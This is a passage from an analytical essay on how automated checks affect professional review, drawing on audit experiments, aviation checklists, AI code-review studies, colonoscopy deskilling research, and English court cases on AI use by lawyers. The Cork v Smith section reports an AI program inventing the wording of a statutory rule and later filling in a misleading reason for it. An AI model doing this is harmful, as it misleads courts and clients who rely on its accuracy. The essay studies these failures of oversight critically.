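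Most of the checklist's average effect came from auditors who answered to management, who became about three points more lenient. Auditors hired by the committee hardly changed, and with only 13 to 15 people in each group, their small increases could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a completed checklist makes people more lenient when somebody wants them to say yes, but it provides little support for an effect otherwise.

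Van Rinsum and colleagues had expected two biases. One was automation bias, by which they meant that auditors would take complete disclosures as a sign of sound accounting, and the other was a bias towards the answer the client would accept. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2018), the published version of the study, puts more weight on the second, which fits the figures better. In this account, the checklist makes auditors less critical, and the effect appears as a bias towards the client, especially when management appoints the auditor.

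The auditors' leniency is hard to explain as a reasonable inference that a company that discloses everything may be careful in other ways. The two groups had the same accounts, so the list added no facts. Complete disclosures also mean the same thing whoever hired the auditor, so a reasonable inference from them should have produced a similar change for both kinds of client.

Another possible explanation is the dilution effect. In a 1992 experiment, Hackenbrack found that auditors gave less extreme fraud ratings when irrelevant information came with the relevant evidence. Reading 14 irrelevant items could have weakened the auditors' objections here in the same way. However, dilution should move a rating towards the middle of the scale, and auditors hired by management moved past the middle on the patent, from below 4 to almost 7.

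It is less certain that a clean result caused the effect. The auditors filled in the lists by hand and ticked "No" for about two items on the patent list and almost three on the terminal list, although nothing was missing. Those who ticked "No" more often did not rate the accounting more harshly. According to RSM Discovery (2017), the magazine of the Rotterdam School of Management, the basic checklist lulls auditors into "a false sense of security". If so, a list with several gaps should lull them less, though a study with 27 checklist users could have missed such a pattern. Going through the list may also have been enough to produce the effect, because it occupied the auditors with small factual questions just before they had to make a broad evaluative judgment.

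The study is limited as evidence about software, because a partner who receives a report of twelve passes has not ticked any of the items herself. The report might affect her less, because she hasn't spent ten minutes thinking about compliance, or more, because it arrives complete and without visible errors. The auditors could not have told the researchers how much the checklist had affected them. In every group they said afterwards that they had looked at the accounting critically, with average ratings of 4.8 to 5.4 out of 7.

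The nearest legal equivalent of the management client is the person who wants the contract signed, who may be the retailer's own operations director, who has promised the new system by September. If the partner answers to him, she can cite the twelve passes to justify letting a doubtful clause go. The experiment suggests paying most attention to unlisted problems when the partner answers to someone who wants the contract signed. However, its participants were mostly junior auditors, and the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so nobody can say which rating was correct.

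### Three checklists and a failing engine

Airline checklists are closer to automated checks because an aircraft can sense the position of many of its own switches. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) had 12 two-pilot crews from one airline fly a short-haul trip in a NASA simulator. Each crew used one of three checklists, with four crews per checklist. With the paper version, a pilot read the items aloud from a card. With the manual version, the pilot touched each item on a screen, and the software then turned it green if it detected that the crew had done it and amber if not. With the automatic version, the software checked the whole list as soon as a pilot opened it and showed the completed items in green, so the pilot had to deal only with the rest. The software could sense about 70% of the items, so most of the list could already be green when the pilot opened it.

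Degani and Palmer report evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring. Suppose the software misses one wrong setting in ten and the pilots independently miss one in ten. Together they will miss one in a hundred. If the pilots look only at the screen, they will miss one in ten, the same as the software alone.

On the last flight of the trip, which tested the crews' diagnosis, birds damaged both engines just after take-off from San Francisco. A fire warning came on for nine seconds. The right engine was producing very little thrust, and the left one was in better condition. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) reports that one of the four crews with a paper checklist and five of the eight with an electronic one shut down the left engine, which was the one they needed. All the crews landed safely.

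In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) use this flight to argue that a checklist discourages pilots from gathering more information when it encourages them to rely on its own display of the aircraft's state instead of the aircraft's instruments. Segal adds that crews who left both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft. Similarly, the partner can learn the notice period from a pass or from the hosting schedule, but only the schedule would tell her about the twelve months.

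The sample is too small to support much of this. If six of the 12 crews would have made the mistake with any checklist, there was a 27% chance that at most one of them would be in the paper group. Segal notes that the analysis had no rigorous statistical test. The count also combines the manual and automatic versions, so it does not show that automatic passes caused the mistakes. Software may not have been necessary, either. Mosier and colleagues thought that having crews carry out the steps from memory had the same effect as this kind of checklist, since both made the procedure more automatic. A partner who knows her firm's twelve points by heart could fall into the same habit without any tool.

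A highly experienced pilot who scored the crews from the cockpit came to nearly the opposite view. He gave the highest marks to the crews with the automatic checklist, including 4.3 out of 5 for communication and decision-making, compared with 3.8 for the manual version and 3.9 for paper. He could see which checklist each crew had, and his marks covered the whole flight. A crew may well manage its workload smoothly and still shut down the wrong engine. This is a reason for a law firm to be careful with feedback forms, because it is difficult to tell from them whether a well-run review was also correct.

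### What the Boeing 777's checklist prevents

Paper checklists had their own dangers. In 1987, a crew in Detroit became distracted while taxiing and skipped the taxi checklist, the only one that included setting the flaps. They then completed the next checklist as though they had finished the taxi checklist, and took off. The aircraft crashed, killing 156 people. Another crew, approaching Houston in 1996, skipped the line about hydraulic pumps and landed with the wheels up.

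Boeing built an electronic checklist for its 777 to stop errors of this sort. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) lists 15 such errors and the feature that deals with each. The table gives five of them.

| Error with a paper checklist | Response of the 777's electronic checklist |
|---|---|
| The crew skips an item | "Checklist complete" does not appear until every item is done |
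| The crew loses its place after an interruption | The software keeps the place |
| A pilot confirms an item that nobody has done | If the aircraft can sense the item, it does not turn green |
| The crew skips one checklist and starts the next | The screen shows the next checklist in the sequence, so the skipped one appears |
| The crew omits every checklist before a critical phase of flight | Nothing at the time; the unfinished checklist appears when a pilot next opens the system |

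The evidence that this works is encouraging but comes from the manufacturer. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which crews made 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Boorman and a colleague who trained 777 pilots reviewed 81 accidents from 1978 to 2001. For each, they estimated the probability that somebody had made a checklist error and multiplied it by the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. An accident with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 would count as 0.4 of an accident avoided. They estimated that the 777's checklist would have prevented 15.2 of the accidents in total. The estimate was 8.3 for a simpler version with no connection to the aircraft's sensors and 19.5 for a hypothetical version that also sounded an alert before take-off or landing. Boorman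 admits that the two evaluators were not unbiased and that nobody had tested their estimates.

The calculation counts accidents that the new checklist might have prevented but does not subtract any it might have caused, for example because a crew trusted a row of green items during an emergency that no list describes. Boeing aimed to avoid new kinds of error, and by 2001 some 7,000 pilots had trained on the system, with good reports. But the crews in the study's accidents were using paper checklists, so those accidents could not show what errors crews make with a screen.

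The 777's results are consistent with the NASA simulation because they concern different errors. Every line in Boeing's table describes a failure to apply the checklist. Pilots in the NASA simulation had to work out which engine to keep, which completing the checklist could not do for them. Myers makes the same distinction, crediting electronic checklists with reducing errors in carrying out procedures but warning that, like paper ones, they can't cover every abnormal situation. Preventing procedural errors may even make it harder for pilots to handle situations the checklist doesn't cover. The 777's software stops pilots from skipping steps by taking them through the list in order, and Seow's experiment suggests that this sort of control makes people worse at finding what the list omits.

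Airline pilots keep an independent check by first setting the controls from memory, in a fixed pattern, and then using the checklist to verify what they have done. This takes discipline. Berman and Dismukes (2010) recorded 194 deviations from correct checklist use, and in 48 of them the crew had not carried out this procedure properly. The trainee faces a similar temptation, because if she knows that software will compare her draft with the playbook, she may stop reading it through first. The software then provides the only check of the twelve points and a poor substitute for reading the rest of the draft.

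### When a clean draft is good evidence

A partner who trusts a reliable tool on the terms it tests is not biased. A pass can also be reasonable evidence about something the tool didn't test, if drafts that pass tend to get that right too. For years, partners have judged drafts partly by their surface, because undefined terms and wrong cross-references suggest that the drafter was in a hurry and probably missed less visible problems too, such as how the draft would work over Christmas.

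An example with invented numbers shows how useful surface errors can be as a sign of carelessness. Suppose that 20% of drafts are careless, meaning the drafter hasn't thought the deal through, and that surface errors appear in 80% of careless drafts and 20% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 40 of the 200 careless ones and 640 of the 800 careful ones look clean. A partner who picks up a clean-looking draft therefore has a 40 in 680 chance, or about 6%, of holding a careless one.

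Now the firm buys software that finds surface errors, and every drafter runs it and corrects the errors it flags before submitting. All 1,000 drafts are free of surface errors, but 200 of them are still careless, so the chance that a clean draft is careless is back at 20%.

| Draft that reaches the partner | Careful | Careless | Chance that it is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, nobody runs the check | 640 | 40 | 6% |
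| With surface errors, nobody runs the check | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Clean, every drafter runs the check | 800 | 200 | 20% |

The software removed the surface errors from 320 drafts and made none of the others worse, but the partner can no longer use those errors to decide which drafts to read closely. Suppose half of the careless drafts and one in twenty of the careful ones contain a serious error the checklist does not cover. The 1,000 drafts then contain 140 such errors, with or without the software. Before the purchase, 88 of them were in the 320 drafts with surface errors, so if she had time to read only 320 closely, she knew which to choose. Now any 320 she picks will contain about 45.

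A partner who keeps her old habits is even worse off. She used to read clean drafts lightly, and now that the tool makes every draft clean, she reads them all that way. She still takes tidiness as a sign that the writer was careful, but the tool has broken that connection. This isn't automation bias in the usual sense, because she isn't overrating the tool, which may be right about every surface error.

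The result depends on who uses the software. If only careful drafters run it, a clean draft becomes slightly better evidence of care than before, with a 5% chance that it was prepared carelessly. If only careless drafters run it, perhaps because they dislike proofreading, that chance rises to 24%, which is higher than for a draft chosen at random. The partner would also regain all the old evidence if she could see the software's first report, produced before the drafter corrected anything.

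Several things could make the loss smaller in practice. The supervisor usually knows who wrote the draft, and a trainee's record may be a better guide to its quality than the cross-references are. The software might make drafters more careful, if they learn from its flags or spend the time saved thinking about the client. Surface errors may also have been only weakly connected to serious problems. A firm could check this by comparing the number of surface errors in old first drafts with the serious problems that partners later found in them.

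### How to tell whether supervisors adjust

A supervisor who knows that everyone runs the check, and adjusts for it, would read clean drafts more closely. In the illustration, the chance that a clean draft contains a serious error the checklist does not cover rises from 7.6% to 14%, so she should give it about as much attention as she once gave a draft whose surface she hadn't seen.

No published study seems to have tested this with supervising professionals. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of early reassurance. In an experiment with professional auditors, *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* found that those led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical in their later work than a control group given no information about risk. Junior staff were more sceptical than seniors, so experience did not protect against complacency. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004),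 in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, report a similar concern among regulators that auditors who think well of management's character may react too little to strong incentives and opportunities for fraud. But becoming less sceptical is reasonable if the early assessment is sound, and neither case shows what people do when a sign that was once reliable stops being so.

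A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether lawyers adjust their review when they know a contract has been through an automated check. All the lawyers would review the same tidy contract, which would include one clause with a serious problem that the checklist does not cover. One group would be told that the drafter had worked without software, and the other that she had run a check and corrected everything it flagged. If the second group spent longer on the contract and found the problem more often, that would be evidence that they adjust. If the groups did not differ, the lawyers would be giving tidiness the same weight in both cases. If the second group found the problem less often, they would be relying on the check for something it does not cover.

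Mentioning software might make people more careful for an afternoon, so a trial inside a firm would be more convincing. The firm could give the tool to some teams several months before others and plant a few such clauses, with a safeguard to catch them before they reached a client. It could then compare how often partners found the clauses and how long they spent on clean drafts. The researchers should also ask partners how many clean drafts in a hundred they expect to contain a serious error. If a partner answers "about fourteen" but still reads quickly, she has understood the change but lacks the time to act on it, and the firm should respond differently than if she had answered "seven".

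Adjustment may be slow. The people in Moher's letter searches could learn within minutes how far to trust the circles, but a partner who approves the maintenance clause in March will hear nothing about it before the winter. If the supplier happens to do its maintenance in February, she will never hear about it.

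## Whether automation frees time for judgement

The usual argument for automated checks is that they free time for harder questions. It depends on four claims: the software takes over routine items, this saves the supervising professional time, she spends that time on questions of judgement, and she keeps the skill to answer them. If all four are true, the retailer's partner stops comparing payment terms with a playbook and thinks about the Christmas season instead. If any is false, a check may still be worth buying because it is cheap or consistent, but the firm can't count on it to improve judgement.

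Most of the measurements come from software and medicine, because software companies keep detailed logs of their reviews and hospitals record what doctors find. In law, the adoption figures from the SRA and the State Bar of Texas show how many people use AI, not how many hours they spend verifying its output.

### What a check takes off the partner's desk

The partner may never have checked the routine items herself. Without software, the trainee would probably have compared the draft with the twelve criteria by hand, so automating this mostly saves the trainee's time. The partner also saves time if she used to repeat the comparison, or if cleaner drafts need fewer corrections from her.

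Tools also create some routine work. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), the six largest British audit firms agreed that an audit team must make sure the data it puts into a tool is complete and accurate. Most of the firms also require a team that builds a tool for a single audit to complete a template, which commonly covers where the data came from, which settings the team chose and whether the tool's logic works as expected. This work may take much less time than testing the transactions by hand, but it adds pages to the file that a manager has to review.

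Whether the partner saves time overall depends largely on what she does with the terms the tool passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her firm runs 100 contracts through the twelve criteria and gets 1,200 results. Sixty of the terms breach the playbook, and the tool flags 54 of them and passes the other six. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 1,140 terms that comply, which adds 114 flags. About two thirds of the 168 flags are therefore false alarms, even though the tool is right about 90% of the terms. False alarms make up a large share of the flags like this whenever most of the work already complies.

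Suppose also that the partner needs three minutes to check a criterion herself, two minutes to confirm a pass and six minutes to resolve a flag, because she has to work out what triggered it.

| How the partner works | Hours spent | Hours saved | Chance to catch the six missed breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every criterion herself | 60.0 | – | Yes |
| Settles the flags and confirms every pass | 51.2 | 8.8 | Yes |
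| Settles the flags and opens no passes | 16.8 | 43.2 | No |

Four fifths of the possible time saving comes from passes that she doesn't open, but leaving passes unopened is also how omission errors happen. It can still be worthwhile. Confirming all the passes would take her 34 hours and find at most six breaches, and a lawyer who reads 1,200 terms by hand will miss a few too. A firm could reasonably decide to spend nearly six hours of a partner's time to find a clause with unlimited liability, but not to find a notice period ten days over the limit.

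A firm would need its own figures to do this calculation, because false-alarm rates vary with the tool, the criteria and the contracts. It shouldn't assume that automation will save time, since the developers in Tufano's experiment saved none when they started from an automated review.

### What audit firms measure

The six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their tools affected audit quality and generally had no performance indicators for them, according to the FRC. Some firms have used data analysis tools for years, so they are well placed to supply real figures. One firm did report how often teams used key tools against a target, but a usage target encourages teams to run a tool whether or not it helps. The firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop better monitoring, and that tools sometimes came up when they investigated the causes of a problem on an audit.

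The firms supplied this information in 2024, so their practice may have improved. In its annual review for 2026, the FRC announced a further review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. Its inspectors saw little use of generative AI in audits during the year, but they increasingly saw AI used to score transactions for risk and to match evidence automatically.

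The same annual review mentions sustained workload pressure and high turnover among experienced audit staff. This is evidence against the idea that the tools have already given auditors plenty of time to think, but it is not conclusive, because workloads might have been heavier without the tools.

### Where the time went at a software company

Even if a tool saves time, someone has to decide how to use that time. Automating some tasks tends to raise demand for the judgement that goes with them, which gives economists a reason to be hopeful. But a firm can need more judgement from its reviewers without giving them more time to exercise it.

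*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of what happened in one organisation. It studies a mid-sized software company that gave its engineers AI coding tools with no spending limit. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes (pull requests) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

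| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a reviewer approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Each developer produced 2.09 times as many changes as before. The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

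By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds, barely more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after. The number of changes reviewed only by a machine rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large. So each reviewer did about as much visible reviewing as before, and most of the additional changes got either no human review or a human approval without comment.

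This is evidence against the claim that people will spend freed time on judgement without being directed to. The company had set a target for output but none for depth of review, and output rose. But AI was writing the code as well as reviewing it, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of automated checking. If the number of changes had stayed the same, the automated reviews might have given people time to examine the difficult ones more closely. A law firm that buys a drafting tool and a checking tool in the same year will have the same trouble separating their effects.

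Some of the results were also good for the company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the share of changes accepted as essentially flat, although one of their measures shows it drifting down from 91% to 85%. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Similarly, counting how many contracts a client reopens within a month of signing would miss the maintenance clause.

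It is impossible to tell from the logs how much attention any one reviewer paid. An approval without comment may follow twenty minutes of careful reading or none, and if an AI reviewer has already raised the small points, a person may have nothing left to say. Reviewers may even have put more effort into each change labelled as AI-written. These changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance than the same author's other changes of similar size, and they drew about 9% more comments. But that time includes hours when the change sat in a queue.

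### Faster decisions in open-source projects

The results from one company could reflect its unusual target. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into a period with no generative AI reviewers, one with language models that comment on code, and one with AI agents, which can also look up other parts of the project and run tools before they comment.

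Decisions got faster in many projects. In those that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time from proposal to decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code between the first period and the last. In those that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. It did not change significantly in projects that relied heavily on language models from early on. When a person commented first and a language model joined in, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two when no AI took part.

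The measure divides waiting time by the size of the change, so if a large change and a small one both wait two days, the large one looks much faster. In the projects that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which may account for some of the gain. Calendar days are also a poor guide to how many minutes a reviewer spent reading.

The researchers found that decisions sped up but review quality did not improve. They measured quality by counting warning signs, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. Most forms of review that involved AI had more of these signs than review by people alone. But the difference came mainly from one sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will show this sign automatically, so the apparent loss of quality seems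 to result partly from how the sign is defined.

In the study's fastest kinds of review, agents usually did the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. After one such summary of a bug fix, the reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project accepted the change. The reviewer may well have been right, but was judging whether the summary sounded plausible.

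Other studies of open-source work have mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably caused it, and some of them may have worked with little review before they had AI. A firm that compares files with and without software could be misled in the same way, since the lawyers who use it most may always have worked differently.

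### Whether people try less when the tool is better

Reviewers may also have the time but choose not to use it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this as a trade-off in which a better tool leaves a person less to gain from checking its work, so she makes less effort. The person and tool together can then do worse than a person with a weaker tool. Dell'Acqua tested this prediction by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse assessments, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved over time.

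The experiment became well known through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, where he says that recruiters with good AI became lazy and careless. Collins (2024) revisits the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*, and asks in his title whether it might be better if the human were asleep. The question is reasonable because the recruiters were judging applicants' mathematical ability, and test scores supplied the right answer. If the software predicts those scores better than a recruiter can, she should usually accept its recommendation, and working hard to second-guess it would only add mistakes.

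That defence covers only the questions that the software answers. The retailer's partner can safely relax about payment terms if a good tool checks them, but nobody will be thinking about December if she relaxes about the whole document.

Later experiments only partly support Dell'Acqua's account. In Moher's letter searches, people searched for less time when the marks were reliable, but Gommers's radiologists took about as long with a good AI system as without it. This might be because radiologists are used to a missed cancer having serious consequences. A partner's incentives are closer to the radiologists' than to those of the people searching for letters.

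### Unaided skill after using detection software

The remaining claim is that supervisors keep the skill to answer hard questions. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

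The study was observational, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists several other possible explanations, including seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and trends unrelated to AI. The doctors may also have kept their skill but changed their habits. A doctor used to marks on the screen might look less actively without them, and might recover quickly if the software were removed permanently.

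*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

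| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a growth before using the software | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Found a growth while using it | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Found a growth later, without it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds of a find later, relative to before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

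The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. The less experienced ones found more while they had the software, but didn't clearly keep the gain afterwards. Their last raw figure is better than their first partly because the mix of doctors changed, with three of the seven doing 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

This is reassuring, but it does not overturn the Polish result. The confidence interval for experienced Norwegian doctors still includes a moderate loss, and the two intervals overlap. The situations also differed, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors did their later unaided examinations just after their centres had made it routine. The Polish pattern is closer to a law firm's, where the partner would use a tool on most contracts and work without it on a few.

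The software can also substantially improve detection while it is switched on. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with the software and 46.6% without it. The gain was significant only among experts, the opposite of the Norwegian pattern. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for an improvement of that size, provided the software is always available.

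A law firm can't rely on software to offset a partner's loss of skill on matters the playbook doesn't cover, because she always handles those unaided. However, the colonoscopy software performs the same task on which the researchers tested the doctors, while a contract check leaves the partner to practise judgement on every file she really reads. Checking payment terms less often will probably make her slower at it, but will weaken her judgement only if that routine work was also keeping her judgement in practice.

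### How juniors would learn to review

Routine checking may help a trainee develop judgement. To compare a forty-page draft contract with twelve criteria by hand, she has to search every page for the relevant terms, and she reads other clauses on the way. She might stop at the maintenance clause and ask the partner why a supplier would want five days. If software finds the twelve terms for her, she can finish the task without opening that page.

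Manual checking doesn't necessarily teach trainees much. A trainee can compare notice periods in contracts for months and learn little except how to search a document. An automated check flags her mistakes within seconds, on every draft, while a busy partner may take a week to look at one. If the firm spends the saved hours talking through contracts with her, she could learn faster than earlier trainees did.

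The favourable evidence again comes from colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with detection software with doctors who had trained conventionally, and reports that the first group later had better quality measures. The comparison was retrospective and involved only six doctors. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". The Norwegian trial is less encouraging, because its junior doctors had no clear advantage once the software was gone. All three studies concern spotting growths on a screen, where the software points to what the trainee needs to recognise, whereas a contract check never points to the maintenance clause.

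The evidence from audit firms consists of expectations and plans. The FRC expects technology to change the skills auditors need and how firms staff, train and recruit. It reports that some firms have begun to hire for curiosity and a readiness to question, partly to guard against over-reliance on automated results. Some are also moving away from the traditional pyramid, in which many juniors do the detailed work below a few partners, and are sending more of that work to remote teams abroad. None of this measures whether today's juniors are learning to review. For law firms, a useful study would follow two groups of trainees, one with the software and one without, and later give both the same contract to review unaided.

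*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software projects, found that most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. These contributors may be experienced programmers who are new to the project, so they aren't the same as trainees, but the pattern is the reverse of the SRA's advice to check more of the work of people without a long record. If a clean report makes a trainee's draft look as safe as a senior associate's, the partner may stop giving the trainee corrections she would have learned from.

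A problem with training could also take years to appear. Many of today's supervising partners can catch what the software misses because they learned to review before these tools existed. Their trainees will not sign off contracts alone for several years.

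## Who answers for an error that passed the check

If the retailer loses its stock-control system in December, its managers will want to know who let the maintenance clause through. The partner and her firm have formal responsibility, meaning they must answer for the clause under the law and the rules of her profession. Practical responsibility lies with whoever actually examines the work and feels bound to find its errors, and it can shift while formal responsibility stays where it was. If the partner starts to rely on the trainee to have read the draft closely, and the trainee relies on the software, then nobody is looking for errors like the maintenance clause, even though the partner still has to answer for them.

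A firm would rarely notice such a shift, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer has read the page. The best public record of one exists because a judge ordered a firm's lawyers to explain in writing how two misleading letters had reached him.

### An invented rule and two reviewers

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) (*Cork v Smith*), the High Court considered a routine application. An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases in a single order. Their draft order would also have released him from liability for his work on them. On 20 March 2026, the court asked what power it had to grant this release in the cases where he was winding up a company.

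A recently qualified solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program cited rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules for a power that does not exist. The real paragraph deals with who may apply for a transfer. When the solicitor asked for the exact words, the program made up wording that read convincingly like a statute. It added that it was not fully confident of the wording, and that the solicitor should check it on the government's legislation website before relying on it in court.

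The junior emailed the text to the supervising solicitor, a senior associate, without mentioning AI or the warning. The associate had once looked for such a power in the Insolvency Act and found none. But courts had granted this kind of release before, so she thought the junior had found something she had missed, and she did not open the rule.

The junior sent a draft letter to the supervising solicitor and the partner a little after noon on 30 March. The partner assumed the quotation in it was genuine and replied at 1.10pm that the letter looked "good to go". An hour later the solicitor said it was fine. She explained afterwards that she had reviewed it only cursorily because the partner had checked it. The junior then asked the program about the wording again, and was again advised to verify it and told that this would take only a few minutes. The junior removed the quotation marks, left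 the words "which provides as follows" above the invented text, and sent the letter at 2.51pm.

The program answered questions and drafted letters, and no software checked the letters against a list of compliance criteria. The case is therefore evidence of how one layer of human review relies on another. The judge made no final findings about the lawyers, because nobody had cross-examined the two seniors and the junior had not given a statement. He had the lawyers' internal messages and 59 pages of the junior's exchanges with the program.

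The supervising solicitor's reasoning would have been sound if the partner had checked the rule. She knew from his "good to go" that he had approved the letter, but she did not know what he had done first. His approval was like a pass on an unwritten criterion. She assumed it covered the accuracy of the quotation, but he had relied on the junior for that.

Adding a reviewer can reduce the number of serious errors found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer who knows nobody else will look finds 70% of them, while two reviewers who count on each other find only 40% each. If their misses are independent, the pair finds 64%. Each would have to find at least about 45% for the pair to match the single reviewer. In *Cork v Smith*, both reviewers missed the same error for related reasons, so the second review added nothing.

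The judge looked up the rule himself and found nothing of the kind in it. He said the court is especially vulnerable to mistakes in such applications because no opponent is there to point them out.

### The second letter

On 14 April, the court told the firm that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rules and asked where they came from. On the evidence the judge had, the program had made them up and nobody had checked.

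The junior went back to the program and pasted in all of rule 12.37. This time the program's correct answer was that the wording did not exist and that the honest course was to admit this, and it drafted a letter doing so. The junior asked it to add why the first letter had cited rule 12.37(5), and the next draft contained a reason.

The supervising solicitor asked the junior where the text came from and wrote that if it was a summary, the letter had to explain that. The junior replied that it was a summary. The solicitor told the junior to describe it as a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z". The junior copied her message into the program, which filled in the provisions. The finished letter to the court said that the wording "was not intended as a direct quotation".

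Before approving the letter, she checked that it described the cited provisions accurately. She was puzzled that it mentioned rule 12.37(5), but she assumed that the junior had done some real research and did not find out whether the supposed summary came from those provisions. Nobody sent this letter to the partner.

A citation check would probably have caught the error in the first letter, because the quoted words were not in the rule. It might well have passed the second letter, which cited real provisions to support a false account of what had happened in the office. Neither a list of legal criteria nor a closer reading of the statute would have exposed that account as false. She needed to ask the junior what they had done on 20 March, and to keep asking until the answer made sense.

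The judge accepted that neither senior lawyer had meant to mislead him, but found that both should have checked the quotation and that they remained accountable for the work of the lawyers they supervised. His judgment served as a public admonishment of the firm and both lawyers. He left further investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself. He suggested that if the second letter had given the true reason and a proper apology, he might have taken no further action beyond ensuring the firm met its clients' costs.

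Pinsent Masons already had a written policy that made users responsible for work they produced with AI and required a qualified person to check client work "in the usual way". The effectiveness of that instruction depended on the usual check, which in this case meant trusting a solicitor's quotation from a statute. The trust was reasonable when a junior could get the text only from a book or an official website. It became less reasonable once the firm gave juniors a program that could generate the wording of a statutory rule. Neither senior knew that the junior had used it for this letter.

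### What English courts expect of a supervisor

The judge in *Cork v Smith* relied on guidance that two senior High Court judges had given a year earlier in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The guidance requires lawyers who use AI for legal research to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. The judges compared relying on such research to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search, so the use of AI gives a supervisor no additional excuse.

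One error in *Ayinde* shows why checking that a source exists is not enough. A barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to house someone while it reviews a decision about homelessness. The section is real, but it says only that the council "may" do so.

The court also placed duties on people above the supervisor. Managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers understand their obligations when they use AI, and courts will ask in future cases whether they have. 11KBW (2025), a chambers one of whose members represented a law centre and its staff, reports that the court cleared a paralegal whom an earlier judge had criticised and instead raised questions about those who had supervised the barrister's training. The chambers has an interest in stressing the paralegal's innocence, but the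 result shows that a court can look beyond the most junior person involved.

The consequences depend on what the lawyer knew. Someone who puts false material before a court can be in contempt only if they knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Carelessness alone is not contempt, but it can lead to a costs order or a referral to the regulator. A supervisor who signs without checking the material therefore mostly risks professional and financial penalties.

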